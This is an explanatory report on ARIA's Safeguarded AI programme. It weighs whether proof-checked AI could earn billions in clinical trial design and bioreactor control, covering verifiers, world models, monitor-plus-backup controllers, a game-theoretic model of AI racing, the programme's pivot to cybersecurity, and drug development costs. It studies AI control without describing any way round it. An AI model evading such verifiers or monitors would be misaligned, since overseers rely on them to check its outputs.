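# The claimed value of guaranteed-safe AI in clinical trial design and biomanufacturing

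## Guaranteed-safe AI, clinical trials and bioreactors in brief

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which people act on an AI system's output only after a separate program has checked a mathematical proof that the output meets a written safety requirement. More commonly, evaluators test an AI system by giving it a finite set of questions and counting the unsafe answers. Dalrymple (2024) objected in *Safeguarded AI* that a clean test result gives very little confidence about untested inputs. A proof covers every case that fits its premises, including those no one tested.

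Dalrymple wrote that document as the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and named clinical trial optimisation among the uses where such proofs could be worth a great deal of money. A 2026 revision by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds bioreactors, the tanks in which living cells produce drugs and vaccines. Clinical trials and bioreactors differ in ways that affect what a proof could be worth in each.

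### World model, specification and verifier

Every guaranteed-safe system relies on a world model, a mathematical description of the setting that the AI's output will affect. The model specifies the states the setting can be in and the rules for how one state leads to another. For a tank of cells, the states would include the temperature and the amount of sugar in the liquid, and one rule would give how fast the cells consume the sugar. The rules may give probabilities rather than definite outcomes or, where nobody can justify a probability, only a range of possibilities, all of which the proof must then cover.

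The specification is a precise statement of what must hold, written in the vocabulary of the world model. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the probability that the AI injures someone, counting only injuries that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing.

The verifier is the program that decides whether a proposed output meets the specification. It relies on a certificate, a record that makes a claim easy to check even when the claim was hard to establish. Factoring a very large number can take a computer years, for example, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Dalrymple wants to use the same difference in difficulty by having a powerful, untrusted AI search for the proof and a checker simple enough for people to verify by hand confirm it. He also accepts a weaker kind of evidence, the record of a randomised calculation that approaches the correct probability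 as computing time grows.

Human experts, with AI assistance, write and audit the world model and the specification. An AI then proposes a design or control method, together with a certificate. If the certificate fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample and the AI tries again. Only proposals whose certificates pass are deployed.

What the users get at the end is a conditional promise. Write *W* for the set of all behaviours that the world model allows, and ε for the highest acceptable probability of harm. The verifier has then established that

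$$P_w(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W$$

or, in words: if the world behaves as the model allows, the chance of harm is at most ε. The "if" lies outside the proof. Nothing in the certificate bears on whether the model is right.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a tank holds 6 grams of sugar per litre, the model allows the cells to eat between 1 and 3 grams per litre a day, and the specification requires at least 2 grams per litre to remain when the next feed arrives tomorrow. In the worst case 3 grams remain, so the specification is proved to hold. But if a batch of cells eats 5 grams, only 1 gram remains and the cells are underfed, although the proof is still correct. Rechecking the certificate would not reveal the problem; only measurements of real cells could. Testing a model against reality in this way is called validation.

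The modeller could have been more cautious and allowed for consumption of up to 5 grams. That model is more likely to be true, but the same feeding plan fails the check under it, so the AI has to propose a richer feed, which may have drawbacks. A wider model is safer but rules out more plans, including some that would have worked. The specification also has limits, since a minimum sugar level does not protect against a fault in the oxygen supply.

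Dalrymple acknowledges all of this. He asks for human teams to audit the models, and for monitors that compare incoming data with the model while a system runs. He also restricts early applications to phenomena that scientists already understand in outline and can measure in enough detail, where the main difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Much of the dispute over the approach's value in medicine is about whether a human body or a vat of cells fits that description.

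### How a drug reaches patients

Researchers first study a new drug in cells and animals. In the United States, the developer then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people. According to *Step 3*, FDA's public guide to clinical research, the application must contain animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, and plans for the proposed trials. A review team that includes a physician, a statistician and a chemist has 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold. The agency rarely imposes holds and gives developers wide latitude in trial design.

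Human testing normally goes through three phases before approval. The figures below are FDA's own approximations.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early evidence of effect; side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a particular population; rarer side effects | 25–30% |

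Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a rough estimate that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The developer of a drug that gets through then files a marketing application, and if FDA approves it, production for the general market can begin. Some studies continue after approval as Phase 4, with several thousand patients. Manufacturing starts before approval, however, because trial participants need doses.

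A clinical trial's protocol is the plan for the trial. It specifies who may take part, how many people will be enrolled and for how long, whether there will be a control group, the dose and route of administration, what will be measured and when, and how the results will be analysed. Sponsors can amend a protocol after a trial has started. The standard template in FDA's *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026) has a section for amendments, in which the sponsor reports the approximate share of participants already enrolled and whether the change is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or the reliability of the data.

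Much of the statistical part of a trial protocol concerns two probabilities. The probability of a Type I error is the chance that the trial will declare a treatment effective when it is not. Power is the chance that the trial will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect is real.

Suppose that 20 patients each take a new painkiller for one week and the standard one for another, without knowing which is which, and then say which worked better. The researchers decide beforehand to declare the new drug superior if at least 15 patients prefer it. If the two drugs are equally good, each answer is like a coin toss, and the probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 2%, which is the probability of a Type I error. If each patient instead has an 80% chance of preferring the new drug, the trial will declare it superior about 80% of the time, which is the trial's power against an effect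 of this size. Against a smaller effect, with a 70% chance of preference, power falls to about 42%. Lowering the threshold to 14 patients would raise that to about 61%, but it would also raise the probability of a Type I error to nearly 6%. Researchers usually gain power without increasing that probability by enrolling more patients, which is one reason Phase 3 trials are so large.

The two figures rest on different assumptions. To calculate the 2%, the researchers had to assume only that patients would answer independently and at random if the drugs were equally good. They can help make this true by disguising the pills and randomizing the order. For the 80%, they also had to guess how good the drug is, which the trial was meant to find out.

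### Growing a drug in a tank

Manufacturers use living cells to make antibodies and most vaccine proteins, which are too large and intricate for chemists to synthesise as they do many ordinary drugs. The cells very often descend from the ovary of a Chinese hamster. They grow in a bioreactor, a tank of nutrient liquid whose temperature, acidity, oxygen and food supply the operator controls, and release the product into the liquid. Engineers call this whole stage of production, from the cells to the feeding schedule, the bioprocess.

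*Advanced glucose control strategies leveraging Raman spectroscopy for optimized mammalian cell culture* (Banner, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes seven such cultures run at University College London and the drug company AstraZeneca. The set-up is fairly representative of laboratory-scale work. Each glass tank held 5 litres of culture, and a run lasted 14 days. Controllers kept the temperature at 35.5°C and the pH within 0.1 of 7.0, adding carbon dioxide to raise the acidity and sodium carbonate to lower it. They held dissolved oxygen at half of saturation by changing the gas flow and stirrer speed. The cultures received nutrient feeds every second day and a little antifoam every day.

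Sensors track temperature, acidity and oxygen continuously, but most of what the cells are doing is harder to measure. To find the concentrations of glucose and lactate (a waste product), or the number of living cells, staff usually draw a sample and put it through an analyser. Banner and colleagues did this twice a day in the runs they used to build their models. They measured the amount of product once a day. Results on product quality came later still, from laboratory tests on samples taken every other day from day 6.

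That last delay is a problem because the main aim is to control quality. A critical quality attribute is a property of the product that must stay within limits for the drug to be safe and effective, such as the pattern of sugar chains that the cells attach to a protein, or the share of protein molecules that have clumped together. Operators can change these attributes only indirectly, by adjusting conditions such as temperature or feed, which affect the cells. The cells do not always respond the same way. In one of four tanks on the same high-glucose plan, lactate built up, growth stalled and the yield was poor.

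Controlling glucose more closely might improve both yield and product quality. In five of the tanks, staff waited until a sample showed glucose below a trigger level and then added enough to reach a target, so the level repeatedly rose and fell. In the other two, a probe shone laser light into the culture, a statistical model estimated the glucose from the scattered light, and an automatic loop held it steady. The automatic tanks gave up to 35% more product and up to 27% less glycation, an unwanted reaction in which sugar sticks to the protein. However, only one automatic tank ran under each of the two feeding plans, and both aimed at lower glucose levels than their manual counterparts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from steadier glucose and how much from less of it.

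A specification for one bioprocess may also be wrong for another, because no single recipe counts as normal. *A recurrent neural network for soft sensor development using CHO stable pools* describes a 17-day culture for a COVID-19 vaccine protein in which researchers cooled the tank from 37°C to 32°C on day 3 as a planned step of production. In *Defining Golden Batches in Biomanufacturing Processes From Internal Metabolic Activity*, researchers cooled half of their 24 antibody cultures from 37°C to 33°C, also on day 3, but they did it to disrupt the cells' metabolism and test whether their software would detect the change.

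### Designing once and controlling continuously

An AI that helps design a trial works offline, before the first patient enrols. It might propose a number of participants, a dose schedule or a rule for stopping early. The verifier can run for days, and people can read the result, debate it and reject it. Ammann calls this kind of system certified decision support, meaning a planning tool whose recommendations carry guarantees relative to a formal model.

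An AI that runs a bioreactor has no such pause. The laser probe in Banner and colleagues' experiment takes 12.5 minutes per reading, so a 14-day run allows about 1,600 readings, each of which could lead to a change in the feed. The verifier must either prove in advance that the controller will behave acceptably from every state the model covers, or check each action quickly enough to keep up. For this kind of use, Ammann describes a certificate that covers the combination of a main controller, a monitor that watches it, and a backup controller that takes over when the monitor detects a possible problem. In a bioreactor, the backup might simply be the old fixed feeding schedule.

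The distinction between design and control only roughly matches the one between clinical trials and bioreactors. An engineer who uses AI to choose a bioreactor's feeding schedule once, and then leaves it alone, is using AI for design. An adaptive trial looks like control because it changes as data arrive, for example by sending more patients to the dose that seems to be working. But the researchers fix the rules for every change in advance, so a verifier can examine all of them before any patient is treated.

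AI that discovers drugs, by proposing molecules or proteins that might treat a disease, is a separate subject. A trial design is a plan for finding out whether a drug works, regardless of who or what proposed it. A certificate for the design concerns the trial's chances of reaching a wrong conclusion. The drug could still be useless or harmful, and a well-designed trial is how researchers would find that out.

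## The economic claim and the programme that made it

Parliament created ARIA to fund research at the limits of what is technically possible. The agency allocated £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple, a software engineer, was the programme's first director. He wanted it to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one field where AI would perform better and fail less often than existing methods, and where full use of it would be worth billions of pounds.

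Safety programmes don't usually have a commercial target, but Dalrymple chose one because he expected three objections to guaranteed-safe AI. The first was that nobody can write a formal definition of safety for the real world. The second was that an AI trained to satisfy such a definition could not compete on cost. The third was that even if the first two objections were wrong, firms might ignore the result and buy ordinary AI. The programme included clinical trials and bioreactors as possible answers to the third objection, because mistakes in medicine can be so serious that buyers might prefer an AI with a proof of safety.

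### Why the safe option had to pay

This came from a worry about competition between the developers of very powerful AI. Dalrymple's thesis includes a simple game-theoretic model with two players, who could be states or companies. Each can promise to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the most dangerous period is over, or can use it without restriction. If there is an accident, both players get nothing. Winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident is worth 1, and losing to an unrestricted rival is worth less. Losing to a cautious rival is worth almost as much as winning, because Dalrymple assumes that a cautious winner would share the benefits.

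Holding back is expensive while it lasts. Suppose the restrictions last *T* years and a player who accepts them earns a fraction α₀ of what unrestricted AI would have earned in that time. Afterwards the player earns the full amount. Dalrymple discounts future income at 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate when he was writing, so a pound earned *T* years from now is worth γ^*T* today, where γ = 1/1.0533. The share of the total value that the player keeps is then

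$$\alpha = \alpha_0\,(1-\gamma^{T}) + \gamma^{T}$$

How large α must be depends on how dangerous unrestricted AI is. Dalrymple argues that the least confident estimate is a 50% chance of an accident. A player who uses unrestricted AI while the other holds back will almost certainly win the race, so their expected payoff is about 0.5. If both hold back, and restricted AI almost never causes accidents, each can expect about α. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the other player also holds back and α is above roughly 0.5.

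Game theorists call this situation a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. An agreement can hold because neither side gains by leaving it. With a lower α, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back, but each still gains by racing. Once α falls to about a quarter, both players prefer the race, and the game is called Deadlock.

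Dalrymple placed three points on a chart of this model. The years and interim earnings below are his, and the share of total value is calculated from the formula.

| | Years of restriction | Earnings meanwhile, as a share of unrestricted AI's | Share of total value kept | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception before the programme | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag Hunt |
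| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% | 68% | Stag Hunt |

The 3%, 6% and 20% figures and the numbers of years are all assumptions, and Dalrymple offers no data or derivation for them. In the appendix he uses 16.9% where the chart has 20%, which lowers the share kept to 66%. His stated target is for restrictions to last less than 15 years and for the economic benefits during that time to exceed 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value. At exactly 15 years and 5%, a player keeps 49% of the total, so the target is almost at the border of the Stag Hunt.

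In this model, the length of the restrictions matters far more than interim earnings. If the restrictions last 13 years, a player who earns nothing in the meantime still keeps 51%. If they last 30 years, doubling interim earnings from 3% to 6% raises the share kept only from 23% to 26%. The result also depends heavily on the chance of an accident. A player who puts it at 10% can expect 0.9 from breaking ranks, and no plausible income from clinical trials would make up the difference. Dalrymple's sensitivity chart, which uses a lower discount rate, likewise shows a Prisoner's Dilemma where accidents are unlikely.

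The 5% threshold is also far above what any one application could reach. If unrestricted AI were worth £1 trillion a year, for example, 5% would be £50 billion, or a hundred applications worth £500 million each. A success in medicine could therefore show only that guaranteed-safe AI can earn money in one field and might do so in others.

### Trials and bioreactors as candidates

In August 2024 ARIA invited companies and researchers to propose such examples. Its call for proposals listed twenty broad areas, from electricity grids and railway signals to personalised education. One was "dynamic optimisation of clinical trials". Another was the monitoring and tuning of bioreactors that produce vaccines and drugs such as monoclonal antibodies. Dalrymple's thesis had mentioned clinical trials but not bioreactors. The call included no estimate of the value of either.

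ARIA expected a suitable area to meet all seven of these criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scalability | The problem comes in versions from simple to very complex, for example with more and more entities to model |
| Known in principle | The main difficulty is not an unsolved scientific problem |
| Predictable in principle | Small differences at the start do not swamp the outcome |
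| Need for high trust | Unreliability is a serious barrier to using AI in the area |
| Absence of bias | The data and AI models are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it |
| Large-scale relevance | Successful deployment could be worth billions of pounds in total |
| Existing baseline | People already handle the problem somehow, so there is something to compare the AI with |

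The "known in principle" criterion is the most restrictive for medicine. ARIA gave two signs that an area fails it: scientists lack even an informal consensus on substantial parts of the predictive model, or they have trouble measuring the phenomenon in enough detail. ARIA accepts complexity and, less preferably, calculations that take too long on current computers. The criterion concerns the main difficulty, so a field with some open questions could still qualify.

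A clinical trial is partly that kind of problem. Someone has to open hospital sites, recruit patients, schedule visits and decide when to look at the data, and these pieces interact in complicated but understandable ways. The drug's effect on patients is harder to predict. If scientists understood it well enough to do so, they would hardly need the trial. A world model can deal with this by leaving the drug's effect open and covering every possibility, much as calculating a Type I error rate requires no theory of how a painkiller works. But a tool meant to pick the dose most likely to succeed has to model how patients respond, which scientists don't yet understand well enough to predict.

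The difficulty with bioreactors is more about measurement. Engineers understand how heat, oxygen and feed move through a tank, but the cells are harder to observe and do not always behave alike, as the stalled tank in Banner and colleagues' experiment showed. Whether that disqualifies bioreactors depends on how much of the cells' behaviour a controller must predict to keep the product within limits.

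The value criterion is roughly as strict as the one in the thesis, where Dalrymple asked for benefits of "hundreds of millions of pounds per year". It looks stricter because it is a total rather than an annual amount. At Dalrymple's discount rate, £300 million a year received indefinitely is worth about £5.6 billion today.

Another weakness of both figures is that they measure everything society would gain if AI controlled the whole activity well, not just the part of the gain that depends on a proof. ARIA set out to refute the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI, and for that purpose only the difference between the two matters. If an uncertified program could design equally good trials and sponsors were willing to use it, the certificate would add little, however much the better trials were worth. The trust criterion connects the total gain to the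 proof, because it restricts the search to areas where people are refusing to use AI as it is. When ARIA funded a clinical trial project, Informa Connect reported Dalrymple as saying that a lack of "ironclad safety assurances" was limiting adoption.

### From pilots to cybersecurity

ARIA budgeted £5.4 million for a first phase of about ten pilot projects. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported nine teams in April 2025, or about £600,000 a team if they shared the whole budget. Two pilots relate directly to the medical claim. Lindus Health, which runs clinical trials, worked with Oxford on trial design, and the University of Birmingham worked with AstraZeneca on bioreactors. Others dealt with electric cars and heat pumps on the power grid, or with business processes.

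In the preparatory pilots, teams had to find out what customers needed, locate data, draft models and specifications by hand, and build a series of increasingly difficult test problems. They also had to describe a believable route to real use. ARIA planned to choose two to four applications for a second phase in early 2026, with a little over £8 million between them, and to give those teams new AI tools for building their models. If the work succeeded, an operator would be using one of the systems in its daily work by 2028.

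The AI tools were to come from a separate £18 million award to a non-profit organisation, which would adapt leading AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers. Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the award was meant to pay for would arrive anyway, and that he would probably have turned down all the applicants.

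ARIA next cancelled the second phase of applications, announcing in early 2026 that it would not hold the planned competition. Existing pilots would run to their scheduled end, and a few might be extended. ARIA again cited the speed of AI progress, but with a different argument. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than the general-purpose chat services through which companies sell it. This plan assumed that companies might hold back AI with dangerous uses, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software. ARIA concluded that the assumption was false because companies had released such AI. It decided to concentrate on defending software against attack, where it thought reliable proofs were most urgently needed.

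Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million would go into tools for writing and checking proofs, as ARIA had announced when it cancelled the award. She wrote that the programme had also changed direction because international agreement to use powerful AI only behind a verifying gatekeeper had become less likely, at least in time to matter. Dalrymple's game-theoretic model was meant to make such an agreement possible. Without it, certified AI in medicine may still be worth building for its own sake, but it no longer has the strategic purpose that first made its profits important.

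Since then ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, about four times the budget for all the earlier pilots. The new projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

None of this shows whether the medical applications succeeded or failed. ARIA made its decision before the pilots had finished, and the reasons it gave concern AI progress and the threat of cyberattacks. As a result, the stage at which a team might have built and tested a certified system for trials or bioreactors never took place under the programme as planned.

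Ammann still names clinical trial design among the uses that could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Her list of applications puts both clinical trial optimisation and bioreactor tuning under scientific and public-interest modelling, alongside climate and epidemics. She writes that the goal of scientific modelling is "not certified autonomy" but models that are easier to audit and more useful for important decisions. Where causes are uncertain, she suggests, a proof might have to show that a model is consistent instead of showing that its conclusions are correct. For a bioreactor, this is much less than a controller with a guaranteed limit on the chance of a bad batch. But Ammann separately lists industrial process control among the systems for which she does want certified controllers, and a bioreactor is an industrial process, so the classification may not be final.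 She also leaves open another round of applications funding in 2027.

### What a pilot learned from drug makers

One of the pilots, SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), looked at how drug companies make and move their products. The software start-up HASH led it and published the results in *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. During 2025, HASH held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. It also built a library of supply-chain processes, worked with Oxford researchers to turn some of them into mathematical models, and generated artificial data for testing.

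The interviews partly support ARIA's view that mistrust is holding AI back. Many interviewees said they could not see the reasoning behind an AI's recommendation, and that this was a major obstacle where patients might be affected. Even when a system made few errors, users often repeated its analysis by hand before acting on it, so the AI added work instead of saving it. A certificate that a simple program could check might reduce that duplication.

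The most consistent obstacle was getting usable data. Some manufacturing equipment stores its records only locally, suppliers may be unwilling to share theirs, and company rules can keep sensitive information away from outside software. Much of the knowledge needed for planning and process control exists only in the heads of experienced staff. A world model would need this missing information, and a proof cannot supply it. Many of those interviewed also wanted to approve or change an AI's decisions before they took effect, rather than have full automation in the near term.

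HASH described six possible uses, one of them close to bioreactor control. When a company moves a process from the laboratory to a factory, staff must adjust the recipe for larger equipment, often through a series of costly trial batches. HASH proposes an AI that would learn from past batches and recommend settings likely to give a "golden batch", one with high yield and good quality. A safety layer would reject settings outside validated limits. HASH's examples are limits on temperature, heating rate, pressure and stirrer speed, which engineers can measure directly. Keeping these in range protects the equipment and the validated process, but the product could still be faulty if the cells respond unexpectedly.

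HASH cites estimates that golden-batch methods raise yield by 10% and cut rejected batches by 30%. These come from a consultancy's account of the methods in general, so companies can presumably get much of that benefit without formal proofs. HASH also cites estimates that Europe loses €4 billion worth of vaccines a year to failures in refrigerated transport and storage, and that the drug industry worldwide loses more than $35 billion a year when products get too warm or too cold. Nobody has shown what share of these losses certified AI would prevent. HASH sells software for this kind of work, so it has an interest in a large market.

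HASH prioritised supply-chain management for its pilots over projects that depended more on hardware, because supply-chain decisions follow clearer rules and early benefits are easier to show. In a later post for the research lab Ink & Switch, HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, described an AI managing a delayed vaccine shipment that is slowly warming. The AI may send the shipment on, put it into cold storage, reroute it or arrange a replacement, aiming to keep waste, delay and cost low. It must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality check, or take stock from a more urgent destination for a less urgent one. The proof would limit the probability of breaking such rules to a small number ε.

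The underlying model is a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Here a token might represent a batch of vaccine, and the places might be a lorry, a warehouse and quarantine. The batch's temperature changes continuously along the way. Although the network is large and uncertain, it fits the "known in principle" criterion well because people built it and know its parts, which is not true of a cell.

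HASH did not report a certified controller in use at any company. It planned to begin pilots with multinational firms in 2026, and in May 2026 it said it was continuing to develop and test systems with chemical and biopharmaceutical firms. It expects to start with collecting data and documenting decisions, then move on to prediction and advice, and only then to automatic action.

### Five premises

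Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann sets out the economic case for certified AI in medicine step by step. The following is a reconstruction of what would have to be true for such AI to be worth billions in clinical trials or biomanufacturing.

1. Faults in the design of trials, or in the control of bioreactors, cause large losses. Money spent on testing a drug that does not work counts only if a better design would have saved some of it.
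2. Scientists can model the setting well enough for a guarantee about the model to tell people something reliable about real patients or cells.
3. Experts can specify the aims precisely, and the specification captures what they care about.
4. AI can produce proofs that its proposals meet the specification, and a trusted program can check them, at a reasonable cost and in the time available.
5. Regulators and firms will give the proofs credit, for example by accepting a design sooner, asking for less testing, or using an AI that they would otherwise have rejected.

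The case depends on all five premises, though each can be partly true. For example, a good model of only part of a bioreactor could still support a useful guarantee about that part. The premises also affect one another, since the proposals that pass the check under a more cautious world model may save less money.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the value could shrink. Suppose faults in trial design cost £1 billion a year and guaranteed-safe AI could prevent half of that, or £500 million. If ordinary software could prevent four-fifths of those losses, only £100 million would depend on the proofs. If firms and regulators accepted the proofs in half of all cases, the proofs would be worth £50 million a year. That might still repay the research, but it is less than the hundreds of millions that Dalrymple and Ammann had in mind. The value would be much higher if nobody were willing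 to use the ordinary software, so it depends heavily on what regulators and firms require.

Ammann observes that a proof has value only if other people are willing to act on it, and that they need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. She has not shown that any drug regulator would give such a proof special weight.

The AI progress that led ARIA to change course mainly helps produce proofs. If general-purpose models can now do the work ARIA had set aside £18 million for, finding a proof should no longer be the most expensive step. The same models may also help experts draft world models and specifications, but somebody still has to decide whether the drafts are right. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann's 2026 appeal for cybersecurity projects, warned that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard. That warning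 was about software, whose behaviour people can at least read in its code.

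## What trials and biologics production cost, and which losses are avoidable

Certified AI can be worth billions in medicine only if faults in trial design or bioreactor control are expensive. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a review of the field, puts the total cost of a new drug at $2.8 billion. That figure overstates the cost of these faults, because companies would still spend most of the money if every trial had a perfect protocol.

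### Why estimates of a drug's cost differ

The $2.8 billion figure is based on *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, in which DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) used confidential data on 106 drugs from ten drug companies. They found that companies spent an average of $1.4 billion per approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed. They then added the return investors could have earned by putting the money elsewhere, which they set at 10.5% a year after inflation. That brought the total to about $2.6 billion in 2013 prices, or $2.8 billion in 2018 prices.

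Economists call this last step capitalising the cost. At 10.5% a year, $10 million spent eight years before approval counts as about $22 million. Investors do bear this cost, but a better trial can reduce it only by being cheaper or finishing sooner.

Three later studies reached lower figures by different methods. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) uses spending data for 63 of the 355 drugs that FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) builds up the cost from the prices in thousands of contracts for running trials. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2025) uses company accounts to work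 out what firms spend for each month that one patient is in a trial, then counts the patient-months behind 38 drugs approved in 2019.

| Study | Direct spending on one successful drug | Cost per approved drug, with failures and capital | Yearly cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | $339 million (trials only) | Mean $2.6 billion | 10.5% |
| Wouters and colleagues | – | Median $1.1 billion, mean $1.6 billion | 10.5% |
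| Sertkaya and colleagues | Mean $173 million | Mean $879 million | 11% |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Median $150 million, mean $369 million | Median $708 million, mean $1.3 billion | 8.1% |

The highest estimate is almost three times the lowest mean. The gap comes from the cost of the trials themselves, which Sertkaya and colleagues put at $117 million per drug for all three phases and DiMasi and colleagues at $339 million. The two studies use a similar cost of capital, and in both about 12% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. The lower figure may be too low, as Sertkaya and colleagues acknowledge, because they lacked data on some early trials and on trials outside the United States. The higher figure rests on what companies reported about themselves, which outsiders cannot check. DiMasi works at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which receives part of its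 funding from drug companies and their suppliers, although the study itself had no outside funding.

The choice between mean and median also matters. When Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell from $1.31 billion to $950 million, while the median fell by less than a tenth. One was a cancer drug that its developer had tested against many diseases at once, and the other was an osteoporosis drug with unusually large trials. The median is a better guide to what a typical drug costs, but the mean is the right figure for estimating a whole industry's losses because the total includes the expensive drugs.

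### Costs and success rates by phase

To include the cost of failures, economists divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering that stage will eventually be approved. If *c* is the cost of a stage and *p* is that chance, then

$$\text{cost per approved drug} = \sum_{\text{stages}} \frac{c}{p}$$

The last three columns of the table below use the success rates and costs from Sertkaya and colleagues. All costs are in millions of dollars.

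| Stage | Mean cost per drug, Sertkaya | Mean cost per drug, DiMasi | Drugs that move on | Chance of eventual approval | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human testing | 12 | – | 68% | 8.5% | 139 |
| Phase 1 | 7 | 25 | 60% | 12.5% | 57 |
| Phase 2 | 21 | 59 | 36% | 21% | 101 |
| Phase 3 | 89 | 255 | 66% | 58% | 154 |

These success rates are higher than the approximate rates in FDA's public guide, mainly because the guide gives a Phase 3 success rate of only 25–30%. Data from DiMasi and colleagues imply that 56% of drugs that enter Phase 3 win approval, so FDA's figure looks too low. Phase 3 success also varies widely by disease. About 43% of cancer drugs get through, compared with 76% of respiratory drugs.

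Trials account for 68% of what a company spends on a successful drug, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. Including failures lowers the share to 60%. Adding the cost of capital lowers it to 53%, because laboratory work comes first and investors wait longest to get that money back. Simoens and Huys (2021) reviewed the literature in *R&D Costs of New Medicines* and found a similar range of 50–58%, while ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, quotes 69%.

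On these figures, the industry spends about $312 million on trials for each drug that reaches the market. Of this, $117 million pays for trials of the successful drug and $195 million for trials of drugs that fail.

### What a better protocol can save

The company spent that $195 million to find out whether the drug works, which it could not have known in advance because a drug's effect on the human body is hard to predict. Bad design did not cause the loss, since even a perfectly designed trial of a drug that does not work will fail, as it should.

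Lack of effect is generally the most common reason drugs fail in the later trial phases. Drugs also fail because they cause harm, because the company no longer expects to make money from them, or because the trial went wrong, for example by recruiting too few patients. But the reasons companies record are a poor guide to how often trial design is at fault. A company that tests too low a dose will probably conclude that the drug does not work and record the failure as lack of effect.

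Trial design can also affect whether a drug that works succeeds. Suppose that 70 of every 100 drugs entering Phase 3 are as good as their makers hope, and that the testing of each has 90% power. Then 63 of the 70 succeed and seven fail by chance. Raising the power to 95% would take about 24% more patients in an ordinary comparison of two groups. At the Phase 3 costs in the table, that would add about $21 million per drug, or $2.1 billion for all 100, and save three or four good drugs at about $600 million each. This could be a good investment, depending on the drugs. But the gain would come from enrolling more patients. Standard statistical software can already calculate how many a trial needs, and a certificate would confirm that calculation but not lower the cost per patient.

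The case for counting some of the money spent on failed drugs as avoidable is stronger, because a company that finds out sooner that a drug doesn't work can stop paying to test it. Companies spend about $65 million on unsuccessful Phase 3 testing for every approved drug, based on figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, or about $200 million, based on the higher costs from DiMasi and colleagues. FDA approved about 35 new drugs a year in the period that Wouters and colleagues studied, so the total would be $2.3–7.1 billion a year. If every one of these trials had stopped halfway, companies would have saved $1.2–3.6 billion a year.

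This is an upper limit, because some of the drugs failed at FDA review, after their trials had ended. Many Phase 3 trials also have rules for stopping early, and under more aggressive rules companies would sometimes abandon a drug that works. Companies also seem to have become quicker to give up on failing drugs. In the latest survey by DiMasi and colleagues, 46% of failures came in Phase 1, up from 37% in their previous one, and the share in Phase 3 or later fell from about 13% to 11%.

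### Amendments and their causes

The most direct evidence on faulty protocols comes from the changes companies make to them after approval. Researchers at the Tufts Center count an amendment as substantial if it applies to the trial worldwide and needs fresh approval from a regulator or ethics committee. *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined 950 protocols from 16 drug companies and contract research organisations, which run trials for drug companies. Of these, 76% had at least one amendment, up from 57% in a 2015 study, and the average number of amendments per protocol had risen from 2.1 to 3.3.

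British data also show frequent changes, though they cover a wider range of research. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* reports that the UK's Health Research Authority reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22. There is no British estimate of what these amendments cost.

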